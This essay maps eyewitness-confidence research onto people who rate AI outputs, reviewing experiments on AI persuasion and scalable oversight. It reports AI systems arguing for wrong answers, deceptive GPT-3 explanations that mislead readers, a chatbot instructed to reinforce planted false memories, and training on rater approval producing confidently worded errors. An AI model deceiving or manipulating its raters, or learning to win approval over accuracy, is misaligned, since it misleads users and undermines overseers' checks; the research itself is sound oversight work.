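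In 2021 Wixted, Wells, Elizabeth Loftus and Brandon Garrett argued that police should test a witness's memory of a suspect only once. On this view, police should treat a hesitant first answer as weak evidence and not hope for a firmer one next time. A courtroom identification is a particularly poor repeat test because the witness already knows who is accused.

The rule is limited because police cannot always tell which test came first. In the shop clerk example, the clerk saw a newspaper photograph before the lineup, and police would have to ask about such encounters to know that the lineup was not the first test.

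### How unsure were the witnesses in the exoneration cases?

If initial confidence is a good guide to accuracy, most witnesses who helped convict innocent people should have been unsure at first. Wixted and Wells say they were, citing Garrett's 2011 study of DNA exonerations. Wixted, Mickes and Fisher write that 57 percent of the 161 cases had information about the witness's confidence at the first test, and that in all of those the witness had been uncertain at best.

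Garrett co-wrote *Convicting with confidence?*, which disputes this reading of his work. The 57 percent refers to 91 trials that had at least one of several problems. In 34 trials (21 percent of the 161), witnesses testified that they had been uncertain when they first identified the defendant. In 64 trials, a witness had earlier picked a filler, another suspect or nobody. In 15, a witness had said they never saw the culprit's face. Some trials had more than one of these problems.

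Berkowitz and colleagues also note that the evidence about initial confidence comes from what witnesses recalled at trial. Police had recorded the whole identification procedure in only four of the 161 cases, and lawyers did not always ask about confidence at the lineup. In the other 70 trials, the witness may have been hesitant or completely sure. Berkowitz and colleagues therefore reject the claim by Wixted and co-authors that no witness in these cases had been both mistaken and highly confident at the first test.

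They are right that the records cannot support such a sweeping claim. But the 34 reports of early doubt are more credible than most recollections, because confirming feedback tends to make witnesses remember being more certain than they were. A witness who still remembers at trial having had doubts probably did have them, and other witnesses may have forgotten theirs.

The 64 earlier failures to pick the defendant support the view that courts should give priority to the first test, since its result should have made police and prosecutors more doubtful. They do not show that hesitant identifications tend to be wrong, because the witness had not yet identified the defendant at all. Taken together, the cases show that the legal system often convicted people despite a warning. They cannot show how often a confident first identification is wrong, because they include only mistakes.

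The dispute has reached the courts. Berkowitz and colleagues report that Wixted told a New York jury in 2019 that in all 91 cases, the witness had made clear on the first test that they were not confident. He also testified that confidence on the first test is the most important factor in judging an identification. Both sides accept that confidence at trial is a poor guide to accuracy and that low initial confidence is a warning sign. They disagree about how much jurors should trust high initial confidence when they cannot be sure what happened before the lineup.

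### Do imperfect procedures make confidence useless?

How much these problems matter depends on how often police follow sound procedures. Loftus and Greenspan (2017), in *If I'm Certain, Is It True?*, a second commentary on Wixted and Wells's review, used a late-2011 survey of 619 American law enforcement agencies. About 84 percent said they warned witnesses that the culprit might not be in a photo lineup. About 69 percent allowed only one suspect per lineup, 16 percent allowed more, and the rest had no clear policy.

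Only about 31 percent of photo lineups had a blind administrator, so at most about 31 percent could have met all five pristine conditions. Witnesses' confidence was recorded for about 76 percent of identifications and 44 percent of cases in which the witness identified nobody. These figures predate many of the reforms but still matter for older convictions.

Mickes and colleagues argue that confidence can still be informative when a procedure falls short. Wixted and Wells showed that confidence is highly informative when conditions are pristine, but this does not mean that pristine conditions are necessary. In one experiment that Mickes and colleagues describe, suspect identifications were 93 percent correct both with and without the warning that the culprit might be absent. A juror who ignored a witness's confidence because an officer had forgotten the warning would discard useful evidence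 for little reason.

Standards for a good lineup procedure change. In 2011 many researchers would have required police to show the faces one at a time, but by January 2017 the US Department of Justice was suggesting that showing them together might produce more accurate evidence.

Mickes and colleagues argue that accuracy rises with confidence about as steeply in biased lineups as in fair ones, but reaches a lower level. This claim fits Wetmore's experiment better than the near-twin experiment, where Wixted and Wells found a weaker relationship between confidence and accuracy. Feedback can also flatten the plot. In Bell's experiment, the difference in accuracy between high and low confidence was 19 percentage points after negative feedback and 9 after positive feedback.

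Confidence may still help a juror rank identifications from an imperfect procedure, but the juror cannot assume that a confident identification is 97 percent likely to be right. The figure might be 80 percent after a biased lineup, and after strong praise it might be close to the accuracy of all identifications. A missing warning may barely change the 97 percent figure. The juror needs to know what went wrong, not just whether the procedure was pristine.

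Some confident mistakes come from the witness rather than the procedure. In research by Grabman and colleagues, cited by Berkowitz and colleagues, people who were poor at recognising faces were right only about 60 percent of the time when they said they were 100 percent confident. Among people who were very good at it, confidence was strongly related to accuracy. Confidence, face-recognition ability and the speed of the choice together predicted accuracy better than confidence alone.

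## How does a rating task map onto a lineup, and where does the comparison fail?

To draw a CAC plot for AI raters, researchers have to decide what counts as a suspect, a filler and a target-absent lineup when people judge answers instead of faces. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published such a mapping, although a paper that used different terms for it would be easy to miss.

The nearest proposal is *Can we trust the judge*, an online forum essay about debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Its author suggests asking judges whether each claim in the debate is true and how confident they are. Researchers could then calculate d′ and meta-d′, which measures how well the judges' confidence separates their right verdicts from their wrong ones. The essay contains no experiment and does not mention eyewitnesses.

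*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) includes a similar plot for members of the public who judged whether photographs were real or AI-generated and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Their accuracy rose from about 30 percent at level 2 to 82 percent at level 7. This task differs from rating AI answers because participants judged where a picture came from, not whether an answer was right.

AI can also do the rating. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) cites an AI tool that analyses what witnesses say after a lineup and predicts their reliability better than human evaluators alone.

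### The correspondences

| In a lineup | In a rating task |
|---|---|
| Witness | AI rater |
| Mock crime | Question whose answer the researchers know |
| Suspect | Candidate answer, the AI output under test |
| Fillers | Plausible alternatives that the researchers know to be wrong |
| Target-present lineup | Item whose candidate answer is correct |
| Target-absent lineup | Item whose candidate answer is wrong |
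| Identifying the suspect | Accepting the candidate answer |
| Picking a filler | Choosing a wrong alternative |
| Rejecting the lineup | Saying that none of the answers is correct |
| Showup | Accepting or rejecting a candidate answer shown alone |
| Blind administrator | Hiding which answer the developer or the AI system favours |
| Base rate of guilty suspects | Share of candidate answers that are correct |

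Suppose a rater sees a medical question with four answers. An AI system produced one of them, and the researchers wrote the other three to be plausible but wrong. If the AI system's answer is also wrong, the rater should reject all four.

Researchers need questions that they can answer but that raters can't easily answer alone. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* (2022) proposes using tasks on which human specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and current AI systems fail. Researchers can then check raters' judgments against the specialists' answers, just as they check the choices of witnesses to a mock crime against the known culprit.

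Fillers are harder to find for a rating task than for a lineup. Police can know that a filler is innocent without knowing who committed the crime. In everyday rating work, nobody has yet established the right answer, so it is hard to write an alternative that is both plausible and certainly wrong.

### The pristine conditions for raters

Each of the five conditions for a sound lineup has a version for rating tasks.

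Just as a lineup should contain one suspect, a rating item should contain one candidate answer, and the researchers should know that every alternative is wrong. A common way of collecting training data breaks this rule by asking raters to choose the better of two AI outputs when both may be wrong. Researchers then can't tell from a rater's choice whether it was a guess, which was also true of Jennifer Thompson's photo lineup.

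In a fair lineup, the alternatives should resemble the candidate answer in length, style and apparent expertise. Researchers could test this by showing people the four answers without the question. These people should pick the candidate about a quarter of the time. In an experiment by Colloff, Wade and Strange with 8,925 participants, accuracy was lower at every level of confidence when the suspect stood out. Printing an argument beside only one answer would make that answer stand out, so each alternative would need its own argument.

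Raters should be warned that the candidate answer may be wrong and that there may be no correct answer on the screen. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied people who checked an AI system's answers to questions about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. They told participants that the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". This warns raters about errors, but it also implies that accepting an answer is usually the safer choice.

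**A blind administrator.** Raters should not know which answer the developer hopes they will choose. For the human evaluation in *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026), the researchers exported 200 prompts and responses to a spreadsheet and hid which model had produced each response. Hiding the model's name may not be enough if the screen still reveals the preferred answer. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about AI assistance for people who check facts, the speaker says some ways of presenting the evidence might be "more or less leading".

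Raters should state their confidence as soon as they choose, before they see a colleague's verdict or hear from the developer. Whether they should also state it before reading an AI's argument depends partly on whether the argument is evidence or contamination.

### Accepting or rejecting a single answer

Most rating tasks are simpler than this. The rater sees one answer and accepts or rejects it, so there are no fillers. At each level of confidence, the CAC plot then shows:

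correct answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

Rath, Rocha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* that without fillers, a CAC plot is the same as an ordinary plot of accuracy against confidence for positive answers. They studied fingerprint examiners, who usually compare a crime-scene print with one print from the suspect.

A showup has the same form. In *Decision time and confidence predict choosers' identification performance in photographic showups*, Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues (2018) showed 384 people a film of a theft and then one photograph for the thief and one for the victim. Choices made with at least 90 percent confidence were right 92.4 percent of the time, compared with 83.1 percent for less confident choices. Confidence can therefore be informative even without fillers. But a witness at a showup learns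 whom the police suspect, just as a rater shown a single answer learns what the AI system proposes.

Rath and colleagues tested whether adding fillers would help by giving 347 students either a suspect's print alone or a suspect's print with three fillers. In the highest confidence band, matches to the suspect's print were 92.6 percent correct with fillers and 75.3 percent correct without. The gap was similar among 105 forensic science students, but that sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

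Despite this improvement, fillers reduced the first group's correct matches from 67.7 to 38.5 percent of matching sets, and their correct rejections from 64.3 to 26.7 percent of non-matching sets. The students were also more overconfident with fillers, even though the researchers told them whenever they had picked one. Experienced examiners seem to respond to fillers with caution. In *The impact of evidence lineups on fingerprint expert decisions*, 43 examiners made fewer correct identifications and gave more inconclusive answers when the suspect's print was among fillers.

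Fillers can also blind the person making the judgement. An examiner who hears that the suspect has confessed still can't tell which print in the lineup is his. *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* reports that fingerprint lineups neutralised the effect of such background information on novices. Similarly, a rater who knows that a respected AI system wrote one of four answers, but not which one, can't favour that answer because of the system's reputation.

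Developers could detect errors without making each item harder by mixing in items whose answers they already know. Rath and colleagues describe a similar plan for fingerprint laboratories, in which an examiner would receive the real pair of prints and a mock pair without knowing which was which. Nobody had tested the plan when they wrote.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI system has produced 200 candidate answers, 100 correct and 100 wrong. Raters judge each answer on its own. In a second version of the experiment, they read an AI-written argument for each answer, right or wrong, before judging it.

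| | Correct answers accepted with high confidence | Wrong answers accepted with high confidence | High-confidence accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without arguments | 60 | 3 | 60 ÷ 63 = 95% |
| With arguments | 85 | 25 | 85 ÷ 110 = 77% |

The arguments lead raters to accept more correct answers, but they also make a confidently accepted answer less likely to be correct. If the developer uses the answers that raters confidently accept and sends the rest to a specialist, the arguments reduce the number the specialist must check from 137 to 90, but raise the number of wrong answers that nobody rechecks from 3 to 25.

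The signal detection model can be used to estimate how much of this comes from raters being more willing to accept answers. If the two kinds of answer follow bell curves with the same spread, d′ is about 2.13 without arguments and 1.71 with them. If the arguments had only lowered the raters' threshold, 85 correct acceptances would have come with about 14 wrong ones, and accuracy would have been 86 percent. The other 11 wrong acceptances occur because right and wrong answers have become harder to tell apart. If raters became strict enough to get back to 3 wrong acceptances, they would accept only about 43 correct answers, compared with 60 without arguments.

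The base rate matters here as it does in police work. If 90 percent of the system's answers were correct, the same acceptance rates would give an accuracy of 99 percent without arguments and 97 percent with them, and a developer might not notice the difference. On hard questions where only 25 percent of its answers were correct, adding arguments would lower accuracy from 87 to 53 percent.

The table doesn't show what the raters would have done with the 47 extra answers without the arguments. They might have accepted them hesitantly, in which case the arguments acted like a detective's praise after a witness has chosen. If they would have rejected them, the arguments acted more like a suggestion made before the lineup. Eyewitness research is less helpful for this second possibility. *Does presenting perpetrator and innocent suspect faces from different facial angles*, a study of witnesses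 who received misleading information, notes that few such studies have used CAC analysis.

### An argument can contain evidence

Unlike a detective's praise, an argument may contain facts or reasoning that justify the added confidence, which weakens the analogy. The invented figures are based on the assumption that the arguments do more harm than good, but real arguments might raise d′. Researchers can test this by comparing ROC curves for ratings made with and without the arguments.

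Higher accuracy would not show that raters had understood the arguments, however. They may simply have deferred to a system that is usually right. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats taking advice as a signal detection task, in which accepting correct advice is a hit and accepting wrong advice is a false alarm. Suppose that a person choosing between two answers is right with probability p and the AI with probability a, and that their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the person takes correct advice at rate t and wrong advice at rate w. The person's final accuracy is:

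(p × a) + [p × (1 − a) × (1 − w)] + [(1 − p) × a × t]

If a person's own accuracy (p) is 60 percent and the advice's accuracy (a) is 75 percent, a person who always takes the advice is 75 percent accurate, a gain of 15 points to which the person contributes nothing. Someone who takes correct advice 80 percent of the time and wrong advice 30 percent of the time reaches 79.5 percent, which is better than the person or the advice alone.

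Recchia and colleagues suspect that deference explains some of the success in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight*, where people who could talk to an AI system did better than either people or the system alone. On factual questions, participants did best when they exchanged few messages with the system, which would make sense if they answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted its answers.

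A detective's praise can also be informative, since it shows that the police have some reason to suspect the man. But the jury wants the witness's memory as separate evidence. A developer who uses raters to check an AI system likewise needs their judgement to be independent of the system, because a rater who defers to it only repeats its answer and adds a human's confidence.

### Raters can check their answers

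The comparison with a lineup is weaker where raters can practically check an output by rereading the question, running the code or looking up a reference, because confidence that rises after a good check rests on new evidence. A witness cannot go back to the crime, and seeing the suspect again adds little more than familiarity. In *Live showups and video lineups*, witnesses who took part in two identification procedures tended to stay committed to their first choice.

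The comparison with a witness remains close for raters who don't know enough to check an answer well. Participants in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues spent about 20 minutes researching each answer online and became more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI.

Checking also changes how researchers should interpret speed. In the showup experiment by Sauerland and colleagues, 93.8 percent of choices made within six seconds were correct, compared with 79.8 percent of slower ones. A slow witness is probably unsure, but a rater may be slow because they are unsure or because they are checking the output carefully.

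### Raters judge many items

Most witnesses view one lineup, so their CAC plot describes a group. A rater may judge hundreds of answers. This difference affects only the measurement, by letting researchers draw a separate plot for each rater and identify those whose confidence poorly predicts their accuracy.

Even a busy rater provides limited data at any one level of confidence. If 57 of a rater's 60 confident acceptances were correct, their accuracy would be 95 percent, with a confidence interval of about 86 to 98 percent. Researchers who pool several raters must also account for how one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Otherwise, a few careless people who rate many items could determine the result.

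Raters might improve with practice or get tired. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, people were 63.2 percent accurate on their first five photographs and 64.2 percent on their last five, so neither seems to have happened. The students in the fingerprint experiment judged only eight sets each, and their confidence did not become a better guide to accuracy. People who rate answers all day may be different, particularly if they learn that the system is nearly always right and stop looking for mistakes.

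### Some questions have no single right answer

Every lineup has a true answer, even if nobody knows it, but an instruction such as "choose the more helpful summary" may not have one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items whose rating criteria can reasonably be read in more than one way. The comparison fails for such items because the vertical axis of a CAC plot requires a count of correct choices. Researchers could plot agreement with other raters instead, but raters can agree because they all believe the same fluently worded mistake. The comparison works best for questions whose answers specialists can verify, such as whether a program runs correctly or a contract contains a particular clause.

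### The answer may already be persuasive

Unlike a face in a lineup, an AI system's answer often comes with reasons, so removing a separate argument may still leave the rater with a persuasive text. *Human feedback is not gold standard* reports that the assertiveness of an output skewed how often people perceived factual errors in it. People also tend to overestimate the accuracy of language models' outputs, according to UC Irvine (2025).

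This weakens the analogy, because the pristine procedure depends on a first, uncontaminated test, which may not be possible for some outputs. In the worked example, the 95 percent accuracy without arguments would then come from raters who had already been exposed to some persuasion, and comparing it with the 77 percent would show only the effect of adding more.

Researchers can avoid this problem with short factual questions. Recchia and colleagues asked people how likely each possible answer was before showing them the AI's choice. This would not work for a ten-page report or a new piece of software, because the rater has nothing to judge until the output appears.

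A rater may have a good idea of what an output will be before seeing it. Recchia and colleagues call this "implicit consultancy" and give the example of a person who must decide whether a powerful AI system is telling the truth when it claims to share human values. The person may expect that claim, and be inclined to believe it, before any test begins. Eyewitness researchers face a similar problem with the shop clerk who saw a suspect's mugshot before the lineup.

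### An AI system can learn to win approval

Unlike an innocent suspect's face, an AI system's answers can change to suit the people judging them, because the system may be trained on raters' approval. If raters are worse at spotting errors in confident prose, the wrong answers that the system still gives after training will tend to be confidently written. *Human feedback is not gold standard* offers preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes outputs disproportionately more assertive.

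The closest parallel in police work is a search that selects suspects because they resemble the culprit, as happened with the composite sketch in Michael McAlister's case. Facial recognition can do this on a larger scale. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* deals with searches of a large gallery that return an innocent person as the best match. It notes that earlier eyewitness studies had not connected such searches to how police build lineups.

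Training goes further than a single search because developers can repeat it, and each round responds to raters' latest mistakes. This weakens the analogy, but researchers can still draw an accurate CAC plot for one AI system and one group of raters. They cannot assume that the plot will hold for the next system. Eyewitness researchers can average results across decades of experiments because people's faces have not changed in response to those experiments. A developer would have to measure the accuracy of confident acceptances again after each round of training, using wrong answers from the newly trained system.

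## What do AI-written arguments do to people's confidence and accuracy?

People usually become more confident in an answer after an AI system argues for it or explains it. Whether they also become more accurate depends largely on whether the AI is right. Researchers have measured both in several experiments, but most published only averages, which don't show how often people were right when they said they were sure.

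### Changed minds and wrong answers

Much of the research on AI persuasion measures how much people change their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than world-championship debaters and professional canvassers, even when the human experts chose the issues, did research in advance and could earn £1,000 bonuses. The researchers think the AI systems were more persuasive because they could supply a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI system limited to human writing speed and message length.

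An AI-written argument can change people's minds without making them less accurate. Researchers can't score a changed opinion about a tax as right or wrong, and someone who gives up a false belief becomes more accurate. To measure lost accuracy, researchers need questions with known answers and an AI system that sometimes argues for a wrong answer.

### Right and wrong arguments in a quiz

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 888 people online to take a quiz of ten two-choice questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Of these, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader, and 354 chatted with Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. They told quiz takers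 that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that its input "may or may not be helpful". The most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive humans earned £10 bonuses.

Some questions were ordinary trivia. Others paired the right answer with an invented one, such as which civilisation had no written language, the Incan or the "Shiamesh". The rest asked for predictions, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. The researchers scored these once the outcome was known.

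People who worked alone got 70.2 percent of the questions right. People paired with Claude got 82.4 percent right when it argued for the right answer and 55.1 percent when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders changed accuracy less, to 78.0 percent when they argued for the right answer and 62.4 percent when they argued for the wrong one.

Average confidence was 66.5 percent for people who worked alone, 75.3 percent with a human persuader and 78.9 percent with Claude. Overall accuracy with Claude was about 69 percent, almost the same as without it, because Claude argued for the right answer about half the time. With human persuaders, overall accuracy stayed at about 70 percent.

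The arguments may not explain the whole increase. People with a partner had to spend at least two minutes on each question, while those working alone could move on after 20 seconds. The extra time to think may have made people with a partner more confident. A group that chatted with a partner who took no side would have helped to separate the effect of the arguments from that of the extra time.

Confidence still predicted accuracy after people had heard the arguments, about as well with Claude as with human persuaders. But Liu and colleagues did not report how often people were right at each level of confidence, or separate confidence averages for right and wrong arguments, so their averages are not enough to draw a CAC plot.

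Suppose quiz takers give 100 answers with 95 percent confidence and another 100 with 63 percent confidence, for an average of 79 percent. Of the 200 answers, 138 are right, or 69 percent. If 90 of the more confident answers and 48 of the less confident ones are right, confidence is a very good guide to accuracy. If the counts are 72 and 66, it is a poor one. Average confidence and average accuracy are the same in both cases, and the more confident answers are right more often in both. Liu and colleagues have posted data online, which may allow other researchers to find out which case is closer to the truth.

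### Did the arguments help people tell right from wrong?

The published figures do show how often people accepted the persuader's answer, so we can treat that answer as the candidate answer in a rating task and ask how well acceptance indicated that it was correct. The table leaves out the predictions because nobody knew the right answers when the persuaders argued for them. The figures for people working alone show how often they chose the same answers when nobody was arguing for them. These figures are approximate because they come from the differences that Liu and colleagues reported.

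| Quiz takers | Chose the right answer when the persuader argued for it | Chose the wrong answer when the persuader argued for it | Share of these choices that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | about 80% | about 20% | about 80% |
| Human persuader | 90% | 28% | 76% |
| Claude | 94% | 40% | 70% |

When someone agreed with Claude, the answer was right 70 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent when someone agreed with a human persuader. In the signal detection model, d′ was about 1.8 for both. People were more willing to accept an answer when Claude argued for it than when a human did, but they were no better at telling whether it was right. For people working alone, d′ was about 1.7, so either kind of persuader improved discrimination very little, if at all. These are rough estimates from group averages.

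The arguments did as much harm as they did because half of them were for wrong answers. Based on the accuracy figures for all the questions, people would be as accurate with an AI system that behaved like Claude as they were alone if it argued for the right answer about 55 percent of the time. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek v3, a language model made in China, and replaced the predictions with questions about personal finance and conspiracy theories. Arguments for right answers raised accuracy by 8.3 percentage points and arguments for wrong ones lowered it by 17.5, so the model would have to argue for the right answer about 68 percent of the time to leave accuracy unchanged. Average confidence rose again, from 68.8 to 78.7 percent.

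If Claude had argued for the right answer 90 percent of the time and people had responded in the same way, they would have been right about 80 percent of the time. That is better than working alone, but worse than accepting every answer Claude argued for. But if people found Claude reliable, they would probably accept more of its answers, including more of the wrong ones.

### A confident tone

Claude wrote about five times as many words as the human persuaders, hedged less, and used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more often. In a statistical analysis, these emphatic words accounted for part of Claude's advantage, and Liu and colleagues suggest that people take a confident tone as a sign of knowledge. The evidence is tentative because the analysis was exploratory and relied on word counts, which don't show how Claude used the words.

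If the explanation is right, it helps show why confidence could rise without better discrimination. A human adviser's tone can be informative if the adviser sounds sure only when they know the answer. Claude was instructed to persuade people of whichever answer it was assigned, so its tone was a poor guide to whether that answer was right.

People became harder to persuade as the quiz went on. On the first question, they followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than a human's, but this gap shrank by about one point with each further question, apparently because they increasingly resisted Claude's wrong arguments while still accepting its correct ones. Some may have noticed Claude confidently defending answers they knew were wrong, or grown tired of its repetitive phrasing.

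People who rate AI outputs may learn in the same way, since they judge many items. But Claude was wrong about half the time, so quiz takers had many chances to notice its errors. A rater whose system is wrong once in 50 answers would have far fewer.

### One argument or two

Each quiz taker heard the case for only one answer, but Claude's arguments for right and wrong answers had effects of similar size, which allows a guess about what would happen if people heard both sides. Arguments for right answers raised the share of people choosing the right answer from 80 to 94 percent, or about 0.7 units on the signal detection model's scale, while arguments for wrong answers raised the share choosing the wrong answer from 20 to 40 percent, or about 0.6 units.

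If these effects added together, they would almost cancel out. People would be right about 83 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent alone and 77 percent after the one-sided arguments. Real readers might do better by finding the weak points in each argument, or worse if the disagreement confused them. Experiments on debate between AI systems test this more directly.

### Longer explanations

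Raters often read an explanation from the same system that produced the answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested what people learn from such explanations. Each of their 301 participants saw 40 questions with an AI system's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions on which the systems' confidence ranged from low to high, and 50 to 63 percent of the answers were right.

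They measured discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the first experiment, people's ratings after reading the systems' ordinary explanations had an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, while the probabilities that the systems assigned internally to their own answers had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. The probabilities therefore contained information about likely mistakes that people could not get from the explanations.

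An AUC of 0.60 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.36, within the range for people who saw the theft in virtual reality. Under the signal detection model, raters with that d′ who were highly confident in 30 percent of wrong answers would be highly confident in about 43 percent of right ones. If half the answers were right, only 59 percent of the answers they were highly confident in would be right.

That percentage comes from the model, but the published calibration graphs are consistent with it. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave many high ratings, and the answers that received them were right much less often than the ratings implied. These graphs are the closest thing to a CAC plot in the experiments on AI explanations. The task had no fillers, so the part of each graph above 50 percent shows how often an answer was right when participants thought it was probably right.

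In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the certainty and length of the explanations. Each explanation began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and was either long, short, or limited to the answer and the statement of certainty. For GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34.

People were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with no explanation, and more confident still when the explanation was long. But they did not become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical analysis moderately favoured no real difference between the two.

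Discrimination was worse than in the first experiment, perhaps because the systems expressed certainty on instruction, whether or not the answer was likely to be right. People gave much higher ratings after "I am sure" than after "I am not sure". In the cases where the wording matched the system's internal confidence, people's ratings were better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The wording of an AI system's answer can therefore make a rater's confidence either more or less informative.

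Most participants knew too little to check the multiple-choice answers. When asked for their own answer, they agreed with the AI 82 percent of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33 percent of the time and the AI was right 39 percent of the time. A specialist might find mistakes in a 115-word explanation that these participants could not, so the result applies mainly to raters working outside their field.

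### Invented evidence

Besides sounding confident, a wrong explanation may contain false claims. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 people to rate 20 statements each, either news headlines or trivia, from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). Participants then saw an AI system's verdict and could revise their rating. Some saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also read an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model. About half the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

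One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation described a nationwide bus tour that would visit several cities. A reader who could not look this up had no easy way to know that the explanation did not support the headline.

A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points on the five-point scale, and an explanation added another 0.32. When the AI called true headlines false, adding an explanation reduced belief in them further. Overall, people's ratings were 14 percentage points less accurate after a deceptive explanation than before it.

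Danry and colleagues scored accuracy by the distance between a rating and the truth, so the 14-point loss does not mean that people got 14 percent more of the headlines wrong. If a headline is false, a person who moves from 4 to 5 loses accuracy on this measure, even though they already believed the headline and only became surer. A person who moves from 2 to 4 also loses accuracy, but because they changed their verdict. The 14 points include both kinds of change, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from changed verdicts and how much from changed confidence.

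The data are public, so researchers could separate the two by treating ratings above 3 as "true", ratings below 3 as "false", and the distance from 3 as confidence. Participants rated each statement before and after the AI's verdict, so researchers could then compare the same people's CAC plots from before and after. But the scale was not designed for this, and someone who chose 3.5 may have been describing a partly true headline instead of expressing doubt.

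Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings of headlines more than honest explanations did. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and they had selected the explanations from several that GPT-3 produced, so it does not show that wrong arguments are generally more convincing. People believed false headlines less when the explanation did not logically support the verdict, which suggests that some of them were following the reasoning. But people who said they knew more about a headline's subject were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation.

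Wrong verdicts also misled people about trivia, but this time explanations had no significant further effect. Danry and colleagues suggest that people cared less about trivia and so needed less persuasion. The trivia results need some caution, because one of the researchers' examples counts "The black box in a plane is black" as true. Flight recorders are bright orange, as the explanation they labelled deceptive correctly stated.

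### Confidence without reasons

An AI system can affect people's confidence without giving any argument. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, given details such as age, education and occupation. Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI system, then 40 alone again. The AI showed its prediction and a confidence percentage but no reasons. Its predictions were right 80 percent of the time, and the confidence it showed averaged 80 percent.

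The participants were right about 64 percent of the time, and their accuracy did not change significantly between the three stages. But their confidence moved towards the AI's and stayed closer to it when they no longer had the AI. In the second stage, they rated their confidence in each prediction before they saw the AI's prediction for that question, so the shift must have carried over from earlier questions. Ninety participants also made a final decision after seeing the AI's advice, and the gap between their average confidence and the AI's fell from 7.9 percentage points before the advice to 3.0 after it.

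A person who is right 64 percent of the time is overconfident if they report 80 percent confidence. During the stage with the AI, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to the AI's confidence made their calibration worse. Participants who were more confident than the AI became better calibrated if they moved towards its confidence.

Li and colleagues also correlated each person's average confidence with their accuracy. The correlation was .172 when people first worked alone, .058 with the AI and .025 afterwards. This suggests that confidence became a worse guide to who was more accurate. But with 270 people, the 95 percent interval around the first correlation runs from about .05 to .29, so the fall may be partly due to chance.

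The correlation also falls when people's confidence becomes more alike, a weakness that misled early eyewitness researchers. It compares people with one another, but a developer deciding which ratings to trust also needs to know whether each person is more accurate when confident than when doubtful. Li and colleagues published averages and calibration errors, which don't give accuracy at each level of confidence.

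No group worked through all three stages without an AI, so practice may explain some of the change in confidence. Half the participants learned after each question whether they had been right, and their confidence moved less towards the AI's. When these people worked alone again, their confidence was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start. A developer could give raters similar feedback on items whose answers it already knows.

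AI help does not always make people overconfident. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) compared different ways of using AI assistants. Its 704 participants predicted how many of six questions they would get right on a final test. Those who had worked without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 questions on average, and those who had used an ordinary AI assistant underestimated theirs by 0.53. The AUC for confidence in individual answers was 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with it. Neither measure differed significantly across the study's five groups. The study tested AI help, not arguments for a particular answer, so it does not contradict the quiz results.

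### Chatbots that question witnesses

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) used an AI system to question witnesses. They showed 200 people a silent security-camera video of an armed robbery at a shop. One group took a memory test immediately afterwards. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which were misleading. One of the misleading questions was about a security camera near where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot.

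The second group answered these questions in a written survey, and the third gave their answers to a chatbot that followed a fixed script. The fourth group talked to a chatbot that used a language model to respond to what they said. The researchers told this chatbot to agree with the witness and reinforce the answer. If a witness accepted the false detail about the car, the chatbot said they were correct, added that the camera had probably recorded the car, and praised their attention to detail.

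Everyone then took the same memory test. The table shows the average number of false details people remembered, out of five, and their average confidence on the study's rating scale.

| Questioning before the test | False memories, out of five | Confidence in false memories | Confidence in true memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.48 | 2.28 |
| Written survey | 1.08 | 0.84 | 2.22 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 0.81 | 2.14 |
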